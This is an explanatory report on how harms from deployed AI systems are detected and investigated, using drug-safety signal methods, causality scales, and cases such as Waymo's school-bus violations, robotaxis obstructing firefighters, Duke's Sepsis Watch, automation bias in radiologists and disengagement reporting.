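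EU device law goes further than US law by requiring makers to report a statistically significant increase in incidents that are not individually serious, if the increase could change the balance of benefit and risk. This matters for AI because the rule could cover a gradual rise in false alarms, although the maker would have to be counting them to notice.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national regulators. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights. A provider may send an incomplete first report and add to it later. An amendment in force since July 2026 has postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built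 into products that other EU laws already regulate.

Even then, the Act will add little for medicine and transport. As adopted, it requires extra reports on AI medical devices only for violations of fundamental rights, because device law already covers injuries. Its reporting duty does not apply directly to cars, which the EU regulates through separate vehicle safety laws.

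## From a cluster of reports to a cause

Drug regulators were searching reports for hazards long before hospitals bought AI. They collect millions of reports of suspected side effects but seldom know the denominator, the number of people who took each drug, so they compare the reports about one drug with the reports about others. If liver damage makes up an unusually large share of one drug's reports, that is a signal that somebody should read the cases.

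### Signals without exposure data

The simplest such comparison is the proportional reporting ratio. In an invented example, a database holds 60 reports about one AI device, 12 of which describe a wrong output. Comparable devices have 5,000 reports, 100 of which describe a wrong output.

| | Wrong output | Any other problem | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device under review | 12 (a) | 48 (b) | 60 |
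| Comparable devices | 100 (c) | 4,900 (d) | 5,000 |

The ratio divides the device's share of wrong-output reports by the share for comparable devices:

[a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)] = (12 ÷ 60) ÷ (100 ÷ 5,000) = 20% ÷ 2% = 10

If the device had the same mix of problems as the others, only about one of its 60 reports would be about a wrong output. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 6 to 17, so chance is a poor explanation. But this calculation assumes that the reports are independent. Twelve reports from one hospital about problems in a single week would be much weaker evidence.

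In 2001 Stephen Evans, Patrick Waller and Susan Davis tested the method on British reports about 15 new drugs. They counted a signal when a reaction had at least three reports, a ratio of at least two, and a statistical test result that was unlikely to be due to chance. Of the 481 signals they found, 70% were known side effects, 13% probably came from the patients' illnesses, and 17% needed further investigation. The minimum of three reports matters because a ratio based on one or two reports can be very high by chance. In the example above, a device with only two reports, one of them about a wrong output, would have a ratio of 25.

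#### What a ratio of 10 does not mean

The device in the example does not necessarily produce wrong outputs ten times as often as its competitors. Suppose hospitals had used it on 6 million scans and the comparable devices on 10 million. Users would have reported 2 wrong outputs per million scans for the device and 10 per million for the others. The ratio is high because users report so few other problems with the device. This could happen if an analyst compared a software-only product with scanners, whose motors and cables can also break. The comparison group should therefore consist of other software for the same task.

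Unrelated complaints can also hide a signal. If the same device received 600 more reports about failed logins, wrong outputs would make up 1.8% of its reports and the ratio would fall to 0.9, even though wrong outputs were as common as before. If instead a scandal at a competitor added 900 wrong-output reports to the comparison group, the ratio would be only 1.2.

Publicity usually pushes the ratio up. If a newspaper describes bleeds that the device missed, and hospitals respond by reporting 12 old cases, the ratio rises from 10 to almost 17 with no change in the software. The effect can be large. In New Zealand, the maker of a thyroid medicine changed the inactive ingredients in 2007 but kept the active ingredient the same. Amid heavy news coverage, reports from patients rose from 14 in about 30 years to more than 1,400 in the next 18 months. Analysts can partly allow for publicity by sorting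 reports by the date of the event and separately examining those filed before the news broke.

### Judging a single case

Once a signal appears, assessors read the reports one by one and ask whether the product caused each event. For drugs, they consider whether the event began a plausible time after treatment, whether the patient's illness or another drug could explain it, whether it stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug, and whether it came back when the patient took the drug again.

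The World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden turned these questions into the WHO-UMC scale, which runs from "certain" to "unlikely", with two more categories for reports that lack information. A case is "possible" if the timing fits but something else could explain the event. It is "probable" if other explanations are unlikely and the patient improved after stopping the drug. It is "certain" only if assessors can also rule out other explanations and recognise the event as a specific effect of the drug, with evidence from restarting the drug if necessary.

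The Naranjo scale, which Claudio Naranjo's group in Toronto published in 1981, uses ten questions with points for each answer. A total of 9 or more means that a drug reaction is definite, 5 to 8 probable, 1 to 4 possible, and 0 or less doubtful. Nobody designed it for software, but six of its questions carry over fairly well to two events from a hospital's scan software:

| Question | Result in the wrong patient's record | Missed bleed |
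|---|---|---|
| Are there earlier conclusive reports? | Yes, +1 | Yes, +1 |
| Did the event follow use of the product? | Yes, +2 | Yes, +2 |
| Did the problem stop on withdrawal? | Yes, +1 | Unknown, 0 |
| Did it return on re-use? | Yes, +2 | Unknown, 0 |
| Could something else have caused it? | No, +2 | Yes, −1 |
| Is there objective evidence of the event? | Yes, +1 | Yes, +1 |
| Total | 9, definite | 3, possible |

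The missed bleed scores low on the scale because the patient might have deteriorated anyway and because switching off the software afterwards cannot undo the injury. In some single cases the cause is clear enough that no scale is needed, as with the kidney stone made of the drug the patient was taking.

Scales make assessors more consistent. In Naranjo's tests, pairs of assessors agreed on 38% to 63% of cases when they had only definitions of the categories, and on 83% to 92% when they used the questions. They could still agree on a wrong answer, particularly if a report left out a fact they all needed.

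#### Logs and replay

Doctors rarely give a patient a second dose of a drug that may have caused liver failure. But when software misses a bleed on a scan, engineers can safely try to repeat the failure by running the same version on the stored scan. If it misses the bleed again, they can change one thing at a time, such as the image format or the detection threshold, until the error disappears. They can also run an older version on the same scan to check whether an update introduced the fault.

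To replay a failure, engineers need a log of the inputs and a working copy of the version that failed. That copy may no longer exist if the maker ran the software on a remote server. A language model can give different answers to the same input, so engineers have to repeat the test many times and record how often it fails. For a car, the replay becomes a simulation as soon as the software steers differently than it did in the recording.

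Withdrawal is harder to interpret for software than for a drug. After a hospital switches off its scan software, it is observing different patients, and a rare failure might not have recurred for months even with the software on. Makers also tend to fix several things in one update, so if failures drop, it may be unclear which change was responsible.

In many AI systems, a person shares control with the software, so replaying an event reproduces only the software's part. Engineers can use a replay to establish what a program showed a radiologist, but not why she accepted its output.

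### Waymo and the school buses

#### The Atlanta video

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street to the right of such a bus while students were getting off. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near the students, and down its other side, past the stop arm. WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* reports that a local television station broadcast video that month of a Waymo car driving around a school bus.

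NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists one incident, no crashes and no injuries. One report is too few to calculate a reporting ratio, but investigators knew the fleet was driving about two million miles a week and concluded that the likelihood of earlier similar incidents was "high".

#### Austin's bus cameras

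The news from Atlanta prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to search its own video. The district had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024 (Ekbatani, 2026, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). In FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, the district's assistant police chief, Travis Pickford, explains that bus drivers had not told the district about any Waymo cars passing them. The cameras had recorded the violations, though, and by late November the district had documented 19, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then set off while a student was crossing the street.

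Publicity led to this discovery, but the evidence already existed because the cameras had been filming before anyone took an interest in Waymo. Publicity may still have affected where people looked. Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of driverless cars, argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that the known cases are probably a small part of the total, because many places have no cameras on their buses. Education Week (2026) reports that the school district in Los Angeles had no documented incidents. That would be reassuring only if its buses carried cameras and somebody checked the footage for Waymo cars.

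#### A software cause and a recall

Waymo's engineers had meanwhile noticed that their cars were passing stopped school buses more often. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes the increase to a software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The cars have features that keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and the release changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. As a result, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the car moved off while the stop arm was still out.

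There is good evidence that the new release was a cause. The first event Waymo knew of came on 22 September, soon after the release spread through the fleet, and the engineers could describe a mechanism. But FOX 7 Austin reports that the district's videos cover the period since the first week of classes in August. Any violation by a car that had not yet received the release would need a different explanation.

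On 30 October Waymo decided to repair the software without waiting for its next regular release, and it finished updating the cars on 17 November. A week later Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025) to ask whether it planned a recall and whether it had stopped driving when Austin's students travel. The school district had requested a pause of four hours each morning and four each evening. Waymo declined, saying it disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk.

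Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, covering 3,067 vehicles. The recall put the fault and its repair on record but required no further work on the cars, since all of them already had the new software. The company listed no collisions and 12 citations for events between 25 September and 14 November. It believed its cars now performed better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*.

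The district disagreed, telling NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Because the update took 12 days to reach the whole fleet, some of these cars may still have had the old version. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter sent to Waymo on 3 December, asked for the facts that would settle this, including the exact software version in each incident. It also demanded video, the software's planned paths, records of any help from remote staff, and the number of stopped school buses each vehicle had encountered. Those counts would provide the missing denominator for an incident rate.

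A pause during school hours would have protected students while engineers studied the fault, but it could not have tested the repair, because the cars would not have encountered school buses. In a later recall in 2026, involving construction zones, Waymo (2026) describes restricting freeway driving until it had found the root causes. It began updating the software on 16 June and returning cars to freeways on 25 June. Because the cars returned with different software, their later record can test the repair but cannot confirm the cause, which would require re-using the original software.

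#### A wrong answer from Michigan

The violations continued. Just before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin was picking up students on an undivided road with two lanes in each direction. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Three cars then overtook the bus in the lane beside it.

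The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from a distance. While it waited, another car passed the bus. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the extended stop arms, followed by one more car. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, five of them driven by people, and none crashed.

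The software fault described in the recall does not explain this event well. The car had stopped and did not move until a person gave it wrong information, so the violation could have happened even if Waymo had fully repaired the August fault.

By the time the NTSB opened an investigation on 23 January, the district had counted more than 20 violations. Accident investigators begin by reconstructing the sequence of events, if possible from records that the company under investigation does not control. In Austin they had video from the bus. Investigators then ask whether the outcome would have been different without each step. If the assistant had answered "Yes", the car would presumably have waited, so the answer the assistant gave was a cause. But the car would also have waited if its software had prevented it from passing an extended stop arm regardless of the assistant's answer, so the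 lack of this safeguard was a second cause. Retraining the assistant would address only the first.

Investigators also need to know why the mistake made sense to the person who made it. The assistant may have had a poor view of the lights, or may have inferred from the passing traffic that they were off. The NTSB did not explain the mistake in its preliminary account, so the probable cause remains open. The school district and Waymo are both parties to the investigation, so investigators can draw on people who know the buses and others who know the cars.

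One detailed investigation cannot show how many of the other violations involved remote assistance. Finding out means checking the assistance records for every incident, which NHTSA's letter required Waymo to provide.

#### Why crash rates missed the hazard

Waymo reported no collisions caused by the software fault, so the hazard could not have appeared in its crash rates. When asked about the buses, the company told The Independent that its cars have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do. Its cars could have that record and still have a serious fault around school buses, because an illegal pass injures someone only if a child is in the way.

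Ekbatani puts the Austin total at 24 violations by mid-January. By the zero-failure bound, 24 passes without a collision rule out only a risk of more than about 12% per pass, so they are almost no evidence that passing the buses was safe. (A Waymo car did strike a child near a school in Santa Monica that January, but NHTSA is investigating that crash separately.)

Human drivers break this law too, and five did on 12 January. Waymo's claim that it does better than human drivers could be true, but testing it requires the number of violations per stopped bus for both, and a camera that records only violations does not count the drivers who waited.

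#### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, into whether the repair had worked. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, nearly three-quarters of Waymo's cars (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*). Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said that every affected car had the new software. NHTSA will also look for the causes of these later incidents (Reuters, in Claims Journal, 2026, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*).

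Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had "received no citations since March". Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that NHTSA's total is confidential and that opening a query does not mean the agency has found that the repair failed.

The later incidents show that the November update did not end the violations, but it may still have reduced them, because the period after the update was much longer than the period before it. If there had been 20 incidents in the two months before the update and 30 in the next eight months of school, most would have come afterwards even though the monthly number had fallen by more than 60%. People were also looking harder for violations by then, which could have raised the number reported.

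Waymo's statement deserves some weight if it is accurate. Its recall report lists 12 citations from about seven weeks. At that rate, the company would have received more than 30 in the roughly 20 weeks of school between the end of March and early November. Receiving none would be very unlikely unless the cars had improved or the authorities had become less likely to issue citations. Some violations also go uncited, including the first event in the recall report, on 22 September.

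Waymo's statement and NHTSA's finding could both be correct. The November update may have fixed one fault and left others, such as mistakes by remote assistants, which the company then reduced by March. To check this, NHTSA would need to compare violations per encounter with a stopped bus across software versions, using video from the same cameras. It would also need to count separately the cases in which a remote assistant told the car to go. If the agency concludes that the fix was inadequate, it can press Waymo for a new or wider recall.

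## What operators and practitioners know, and when it is reliable

Austin's bus drivers had not told their school district about the Waymo cars that passed them, but San Francisco's firefighters wrote reports when driverless cars got in their way. In January 2023 a Cruise car drove into a fire scene towards the hoses on the ground, and stopped only after firefighters smashed its front window. By early August the fire department had logged 55 incidents that year in which driverless cars interfered with its work.

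### Observation, inference and skill

A firefighter who writes that a driverless car blocked the station's exit for four minutes is describing what she saw, and others can check her account against the car's logs. If she adds that the car cannot recognise a fire engine, she is inferring the cause, and she may be wrong, because the car may have had nowhere to go.

On 14 August 2023, San Francisco firefighters reported that two stopped Cruise cars had delayed an ambulance carrying a badly injured man, who later died, and that the delay had contributed to the outcome. Cruise replied that the ambulance had a clear path and left as soon as the crew had loaded the patient. Video can show where the cars stood and when the ambulance left, but neither the firefighters nor Cruise could determine at the scene whether a shorter delay would have saved the man, because that is a medical question.

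Firefighters also have skills they cannot fully describe, such as sensing that the driver ahead has not noticed the siren. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge and wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". GRADE separates experts' observations from their opinions, but it cannot rate a skill, because a skill is not a statement that can be true or false. Researchers can instead measure how well people perform, or help them describe what they are responding to.

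### Robotaxis at emergency scenes

The 55 reports established that driverless cars had repeatedly obstructed firefighters, but not at what rate. Cruise said its cars had encountered emergency vehicles more than 168,000 times in San Francisco in the first seven months of 2023. Even if all 55 incidents had involved Cruise, that would be fewer than one per 3,000 encounters. But an encounter could mean passing an ambulance on a wide street, and firefighters probably did not report every obstruction. A more useful denominator would be the number of times a driverless car came upon a working fire crew or had to make way for one.

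State regulators knew of the firefighters' complaints when they voted on 10 August to let Cruise and Waymo run paid driverless services throughout the city at all hours. A week later, a Cruise car carrying a passenger collided with a fire engine answering a call, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles asked the company to halve its fleet.

Nearly three years later, NHTSA described the same problem nationally. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the industry on 8 July 2026 about a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders (Claims Journal (2026), in *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says*). Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. Morrison called this a "functional insufficiency", meaning that the system lacks an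 ability it needs even if no part has broken. NHTSA wanted developers to present solutions by the end of the month but specified no penalties (Popa (2026), in *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*).

NHTSA's letter shows that the firefighters had identified a lasting hazard. It does not show whether the problem has become more or less common per mile since 2023, because NHTSA named no companies or incidents and gave no rate. Like the illegal passes of school buses, the hazard would not show up in crash data, because a car can block an ambulance without hitting anything.

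### Sepsis Watch as designed and as used

People who design a system have to imagine how others will work with it. Safety researchers compare this imagined work, which they call work as designed, with work as done, which includes shortcuts, extra checks and favours missing from the written procedure. The difference can be large even for a simple task. *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, a 2020 article in Wired, reports that when Google tried out software for detecting diabetic eye disease in Thai clinics, the software rejected more than 20% of patients' images, partly because of variable lighting.

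One of the most detailed studies of such a difference concerns Sepsis Watch, which Duke University's hospital in North Carolina introduced in its emergency department in November 2018. An earlier alert system there had failed. It could produce more than 100 pop-ups a day for one high-risk patient, and staff cancelled 86% of its notifications. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019), written by members of the team behind Sepsis Watch, describes what they built instead. Madeleine Clare Elish, an independently funded anthropologist, took part in the research, which included 27 interviews and more than 30 hours of observation.

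#### The procedure

The software calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every hour and shows patients above 60% in red on a tablet. A rapid response nurse, who normally helps patients elsewhere in the hospital whose condition is worsening, watches the tablet. The designers told her to phone the emergency physician about every red patient and every patient who already met the criteria for sepsis. The physician decides whether to treat, and the nurse moves the patient to the treatment list or the no-treatment list only after the call. At the 60% threshold, four of every five red patients would not develop sepsis, so most calls about red patients would be false alarms.

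#### What the nurses did

Before calling the physician, the nurses began reading the patient's record so that they could present the whole case and answer questions. The software gave no reasons for its scores, so a nurse who had read only the tablet could say little more than that it showed the patient as red. Sendak and colleagues had not planned this record review, and they credit it with helping the system to work. They also found that staff may have given the scores too much weight at first and adjusted later.

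The nurses' calls to physicians reversed the usual order of authority. One nurse remembered thinking, "Are you kidding me?" (Hao, 2023, *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked*). Some physicians, busy with broken bones and psychiatric emergencies, found the calls a nuisance. The nurses responded by discussing several patients in one daily call, when the physicians were least busy. In *Repairing Innovation*, their report on the system, Elish and Watkins call such adjustments repair work and argue that hospitals tend to overlook and undervalue it.

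Batching the calls may have kept physicians willing to listen, but it could also have dangerously delayed some warnings. Duke's data showed that patients developed sepsis an average of about two hours after admission, and a patient flagged red just after the daily call could wait almost a day for the next one. A hospital would not find this delay by measuring the software's accuracy or reading the written procedure, but it could by comparing the time of each alert with the time of the call.

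The nurses' work also makes it harder to say what caused any improvement. Managers at Duke believed that Sepsis Watch had greatly improved care. Royer (2020), in a summary also titled *Repairing Innovation*, reports that Elish and Watkins wondered whether any improvement came from the nurses' calls keeping sepsis in physicians' minds, rather than from the alerts themselves. A trial could separate the two effects by having nurses in some departments call about patients they had picked without the software. Until someone runs such a trial, a hospital that buys the model but has no nurses to make the calls shouldn't expect Duke's results.

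This evidence comes from one hospital, and people who built the system helped study it. But other observers could confirm the nurses' habits, which revealed a part of the system that its designers had left out. Duke's one-page fact sheet for the model also gives staff's knowledge a formal role by instructing users to stop using the model if clinicians raise concerns about how it is used.

### Two conditions for reliable intuition

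A nurse may also feel that a patient is getting worse but be unable to explain why. Psychologists have long disagreed about how far to trust such feelings. Gary Klein studied fire commanders who made good decisions without comparing options, while Daniel Kahneman studied the errors of confident experts. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the two tried to find out where they disagreed and ended up agreeing on most points.

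Kahneman and Klein treat skilled intuition as recognition. An experienced nurse sees that a baby is ill in much the same way as she sees that a friend is tired. This works only if the environment is regular enough to offer valid cues and the person has had an adequate opportunity to learn them through practice and good feedback. Chess meets both conditions, but picking shares meets neither very well, because share prices already reflect any public information that could predict them.

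People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who was good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling their tongues and did not wash his hands between patients, so he was infecting them.

Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy because people feel sure when their information is consistent, even if it is flimsy. A person may also be expert at one task but not at another that looks similar. Kahneman and Klein therefore recommend judging an intuition by the environment and by the person's history of learning in it.

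#### A radiologist

Scans contain plenty of valid cues, but radiologists get more reliable feedback on the cancers they find than on those they miss. At the rates in the control group of the MASAI trial, a radiologist who reads 5,000 women's mammograms a year would help to find 25 cancers, which biopsies would soon confirm. About nine missed cancers would emerge over the next two years, possibly at another hospital, and she might never hear of them.

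A radiologist who uses screening software will learn more about its false alarms than about the cancers it misses. If she says that it often mistakes a particular kind of harmless calcium deposit for cancer, she has probably seen enough examples to be right, but she probably has no way of knowing whether it rarely misses a cancer. A screening programme can improve her judgement by sending her the earlier images of every patient diagnosed with cancer after a normal result.

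#### A safety driver

A safety driver sees the same kinds of junctions, lane changes and pedestrians every day and learns at once whether the car handled them, so she can become good at predicting when it will hesitate or brake hard. But her knowledge may be out of date after the next software update.

Takeovers give the driver much worse feedback. If she grabs the wheel and there is no crash, she may conclude that she prevented one, but the car might have braked safely a moment later. Like the typhoid doctor, she can't tell because her own action affected the outcome. Engineers can give her some of the missing feedback by simulating what the car would have done. She also gets almost no practice with the rarest dangers, so years of experience do not qualify her to estimate how often the car would kill someone.

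#### A remote assistant

The remote assistant may have the worst conditions for learning. She sees a situation for a few seconds through the car's cameras, answers a question and moves on to another car. In the Austin case, the assistant's wrong answer about the school bus led to no crash, so the outcome alone did not reveal the mistake. An assistant could give the same wrong answer many times and grow more confident each time.

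Her employer can change this cheaply by mixing recorded scenes with known answers into her work and telling her immediately whether she was right. These could include rare scenes, such as a school bus that other drivers are illegally passing. Her score on the recorded scenes would also be much better evidence of her reliability than her years in the job.

### The case against best practices

Rules drawn from research may sometimes make skilled experts' decisions worse. Klein, Woods and colleagues (2016) argue this against evidence-based medicine in *Can We Trust Best Practices?* They accept that data should generally outweigh intuition, but they dispute that research can supply rules of the form "if X, do Y" that clinicians need only apply.

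A treatment rule is useful only once somebody has recognised the problem. Low blood pressure, a fast pulse and rapid breathing could point to sepsis, heart failure or a flare-up of lung disease, and they mean different things in a newborn and in an 85-year-old with diabetes. Rules can also conflict. A patient with severe asthma needs steroids, but steroids raise blood sugar, so a patient who also has diabetes needs a doctor who can balance the two conditions. Klein and colleagues add that clinicians must recognise when a treatment plan is failing and be willing to consider remedies outside the rules. They do not object to checklists for orderly tasks, such as inserting a tube into a large vein, where a checklist has sharply reduced infections.

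They also point out that evidence changes. Doctors once treated stomach ulcers as the result of excess acid and stress. Barry Marshall looked for a bacterium in ulcer patients but at first found none, because laboratory staff threw the cultures away after a few days. The bacterium appeared when staff accidentally left some cultures to grow longer.

Defenders of evidence-based medicine can answer that its founders never wanted doctors to follow rules blindly, as Sackett and colleagues said in 1996. The ulcer case also supports them, because better evidence corrected a mistake that experienced doctors' intuition had not. Klein and colleagues concede that physicians get little feedback on rare conditions and may never learn what happened to patients they referred elsewhere.

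Research on prediction gives defenders of rules a stronger reply. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients from personality tests, then built a simple formula to imitate each one. According to Kahneman and Klein, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Unlike people, a formula always gives the same answer to the same case.

The reliability of a practitioner's judgment therefore depends largely on whether they know something that the rule leaves out. A nurse has a good reason to doubt a sepsis alert if she knows the patient's pulse is high because he has just climbed the stairs. If she doubts it because he looks well, her hospital should find out how often patients who looked well to her turned out to have sepsis.

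### Automation bias and satisfied users

Users of an AI system may not notice its mistakes because they have accepted them. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong, or to overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists graded 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. Experience gave only partial protection against wrong suggestions. Some of the drop in accuracy with wrong suggestions may reflect how hard those images were.

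In a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians a language model's advice on six written cases. For half of the physicians, the advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors. All 44 had been trained to use AI. Those who saw the errors scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for the others, which suggests that training does not stop wrong advice from misleading physicians. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a similar drop in accuracy in an experiment with biased advice.

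Advice in these experiments was wrong far more often than most hospitals would tolerate, so the drops do not translate directly into harm per patient. But people may be less alert when errors are rare. A clinician who has accepted a wrong answer will not report it as a failure, so user reports will tend to leave out the errors that users did not notice.

User satisfaction is even weaker evidence. In the 2025 study of Penda Health's assistant in Nairobi, all the surveyed clinicians who used it said it improved the quality of their care, three-quarters of them substantially. Reviewers found fewer errors in their records, but neither that study nor the later randomised trial clearly showed that patients did better. Although the clinicians could see the assistant's advice and the plans they changed, they could not see how the same patients would have fared without it.

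Drivers can make a more dangerous mistake by trusting a system too much. IIHS surveyed regular users of driver-assistance systems in 2022 and found that 53% of those with General Motors' Super Cruise and 42% of those with Tesla's Autopilot were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, although both systems require constant attention. These users had learned to relax over months of uneventful driving, but as the zero-failure bound shows, one person's uneventful months provide almost no evidence about rare crashes.

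### Interventions as data

Operators also reveal what they think of a system when they overrule it. A safety driver who takes over or an operator who dismisses an alert leaves a record at the time, so nobody has to rely on memory. But the record is of a person's decision, which depends only partly on how well the system performed.

#### Disengagements in California

For years, California required companies testing self-driving cars on its roads to report their mileage and disengagements. A company had to count a disengagement if the technology failed or safety required the test driver to take control. Journalists used the reports to rank companies by miles per disengagement, although the Department of Motor Vehicles never intended them for that. Lin and colleagues explain that companies chose different routes, vehicles and testing strategies, and that the reports left out driving in other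 states and on private roads. A company that drove mostly on quiet streets could outrank a better one that sought out difficult junctions.

Companies also had to decide which takeovers were needed for safety. In Apple's report for 2018, the takeover rate fell sharply, mostly because the company changed which takeovers it counted. At first it counted nearly every one and had about one per 1.1 miles. From July it counted only "important" ones, which might have led to a safety problem or a traffic violation, and reported 28 in 56,135 miles, or one per 2,005 miles.

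Ranking companies by disengagements can also reward more dangerous testing, because a company can improve its figure by telling test drivers to wait longer before taking over.

Disengagements are much more useful to engineers who investigate each one. For a 2020 paper on its driving in Arizona, Waymo simulated what would have happened if its test drivers had not taken over. In about 6.1 million miles, its cars had 18 actual collisions or other contacts, and the simulations added 29, so counting only actual contacts would have missed most of the 47. The simulated contacts depend on Waymo's assumptions about how other people would have reacted, but they come closer to showing what matters, which is what the software would have done by itself.

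#### California's replacement

Lin and colleagues note that California has since adopted rules that extend safety reporting beyond disengagements. In April 2025 the department proposed replacing disengagement reports with reports of system failures that affect driving, and adding data on hard braking and immobilised vehicles. A car's own records can show that it braked hard or stood still for ten minutes, so these counts depend less on a test driver's caution and can also be collected from cars without a driver.

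Reports of immobilised cars would capture part of what San Francisco's firefighters had to record themselves. Reports of hard braking are more difficult to interpret, because a car that brakes hard for a child has done the right thing. Since July 2026, a separate state law has allowed police to issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. Those notices will depend on someone observing the violation, as the citations for passing school buses did in Austin.

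#### Clinicians' overrides

Duke's staff cancelled 86% of the old sepsis system's notifications. This sounds like a verdict on the system, but an override rate does not show whether the overrides were right. Suppose two hospitals each receive 100 sepsis alerts, and 20 of the patients really have sepsis, the same proportion as among Duke's red patients:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
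| Alerts | 100 | 100 |
| Alerts that staff override | 80 | 80 |
| Patients with sepsis among the overridden alerts | 0 | 16 |

Hospitals A and B both have an override rate of 80%. Staff at Hospital A rejected every false alarm and nothing else. Staff at Hospital B dismissed alerts without regard to the patient, perhaps because they were exhausted, and turned away 16 of the 20 patients who needed treatment.

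A low override rate is just as ambiguous. It can mean the advice is good, that clinicians trust it too much, or that accepting it takes one click while rejecting it takes a written explanation. Junior staff may also hesitate to overrule a system their managers have praised.

To learn from overrides, a hospital needs to record who made each one and why, and follow up the patients. It should also check a sample of accepted alerts, since automation bias would show up there. If one nurse overrides far more alerts than her colleagues, she may be careless or may have noticed something they have missed, and her patients' outcomes can help show which.

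### Turning knowledge into evidence others can check

#### Interviews about particular cases

People who cannot explain their skill in general terms can often describe what they saw on a particular day. Cognitive task analysis is a family of interview methods that rely on this. The interviewer asks for a specific incident, then asks at each step of it what the person noticed and what would have changed their mind.

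In 1993 Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter used the method with nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could recognise dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not say how they did it. The researchers used the interviews to identify a range of cues, some of which had not appeared in the medical or nursing literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Kahneman and Klein report that later work confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and turned them into a training programme.

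Nurses at two hospitals agreed on the cues, so the cues are unlikely to be one group's folklore, but nurses with similar training could share a mistake. In a stricter test, nurses would record the cues for every baby before the blood results arrive, and researchers would then compare the records of babies with and without infections. Similarly, if a radiologist thinks that software misses bleeds near the base of the skull, her hospital could test this by running the software on stored scans with confirmed bleeds there and elsewhere.

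#### Estimates from calibrated experts

Sometimes a hospital needs a number that nobody has measured, such as the share of missed bleeds that staff would notice. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method for testing experts before relying on their estimates. The organisers ask each expert questions from the same field to which they already know the answers. For each question, the expert gives a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. The organisers then give more weight to experts whose ranges are accurate and narrow.

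With 20 test questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about two true values outside her ranges. If six fall outside, she is probably overconfident, since a well-calibrated expert would have six or more outside only about 1% of the time. The test works only if the questions resemble the one that matters. A radiologist may be well calibrated about how common bleeds are but poorly calibrated about how many the software misses.

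#### Hazard analysis with clinicians

Clinicians can also help find hazards before a system goes into use. *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)* describes a University of York project on the safety of automated infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's vein. Among other questions, the project examined how well current methods could evaluate such pumps.

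For *Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Sujan, White and colleagues (2022) interviewed four intensive care patients, 13 hospital staff, five technology developers and four regulators. They gave everyone the same scenario, in which a 68-year-old man with diabetes and sepsis needs insulin. In the ordinary version, a nurse checks about 70 pieces of information by hand and adjusts the dose as blood sugar changes. In the most advanced version, the pump selects a protocol and adjusts the dose itself within set limits.

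Some people in every group thought that AI could make care safer, for example because a machine does not get tired or distracted when calculating a dose. Sujan and colleagues caution that decades of research on automation have shown this view to be too simple. The pump was hypothetical, so participants' expectations of it were inferences. The staff did know from observation how they already gave insulin, and a hazard analysis can start from that knowledge.

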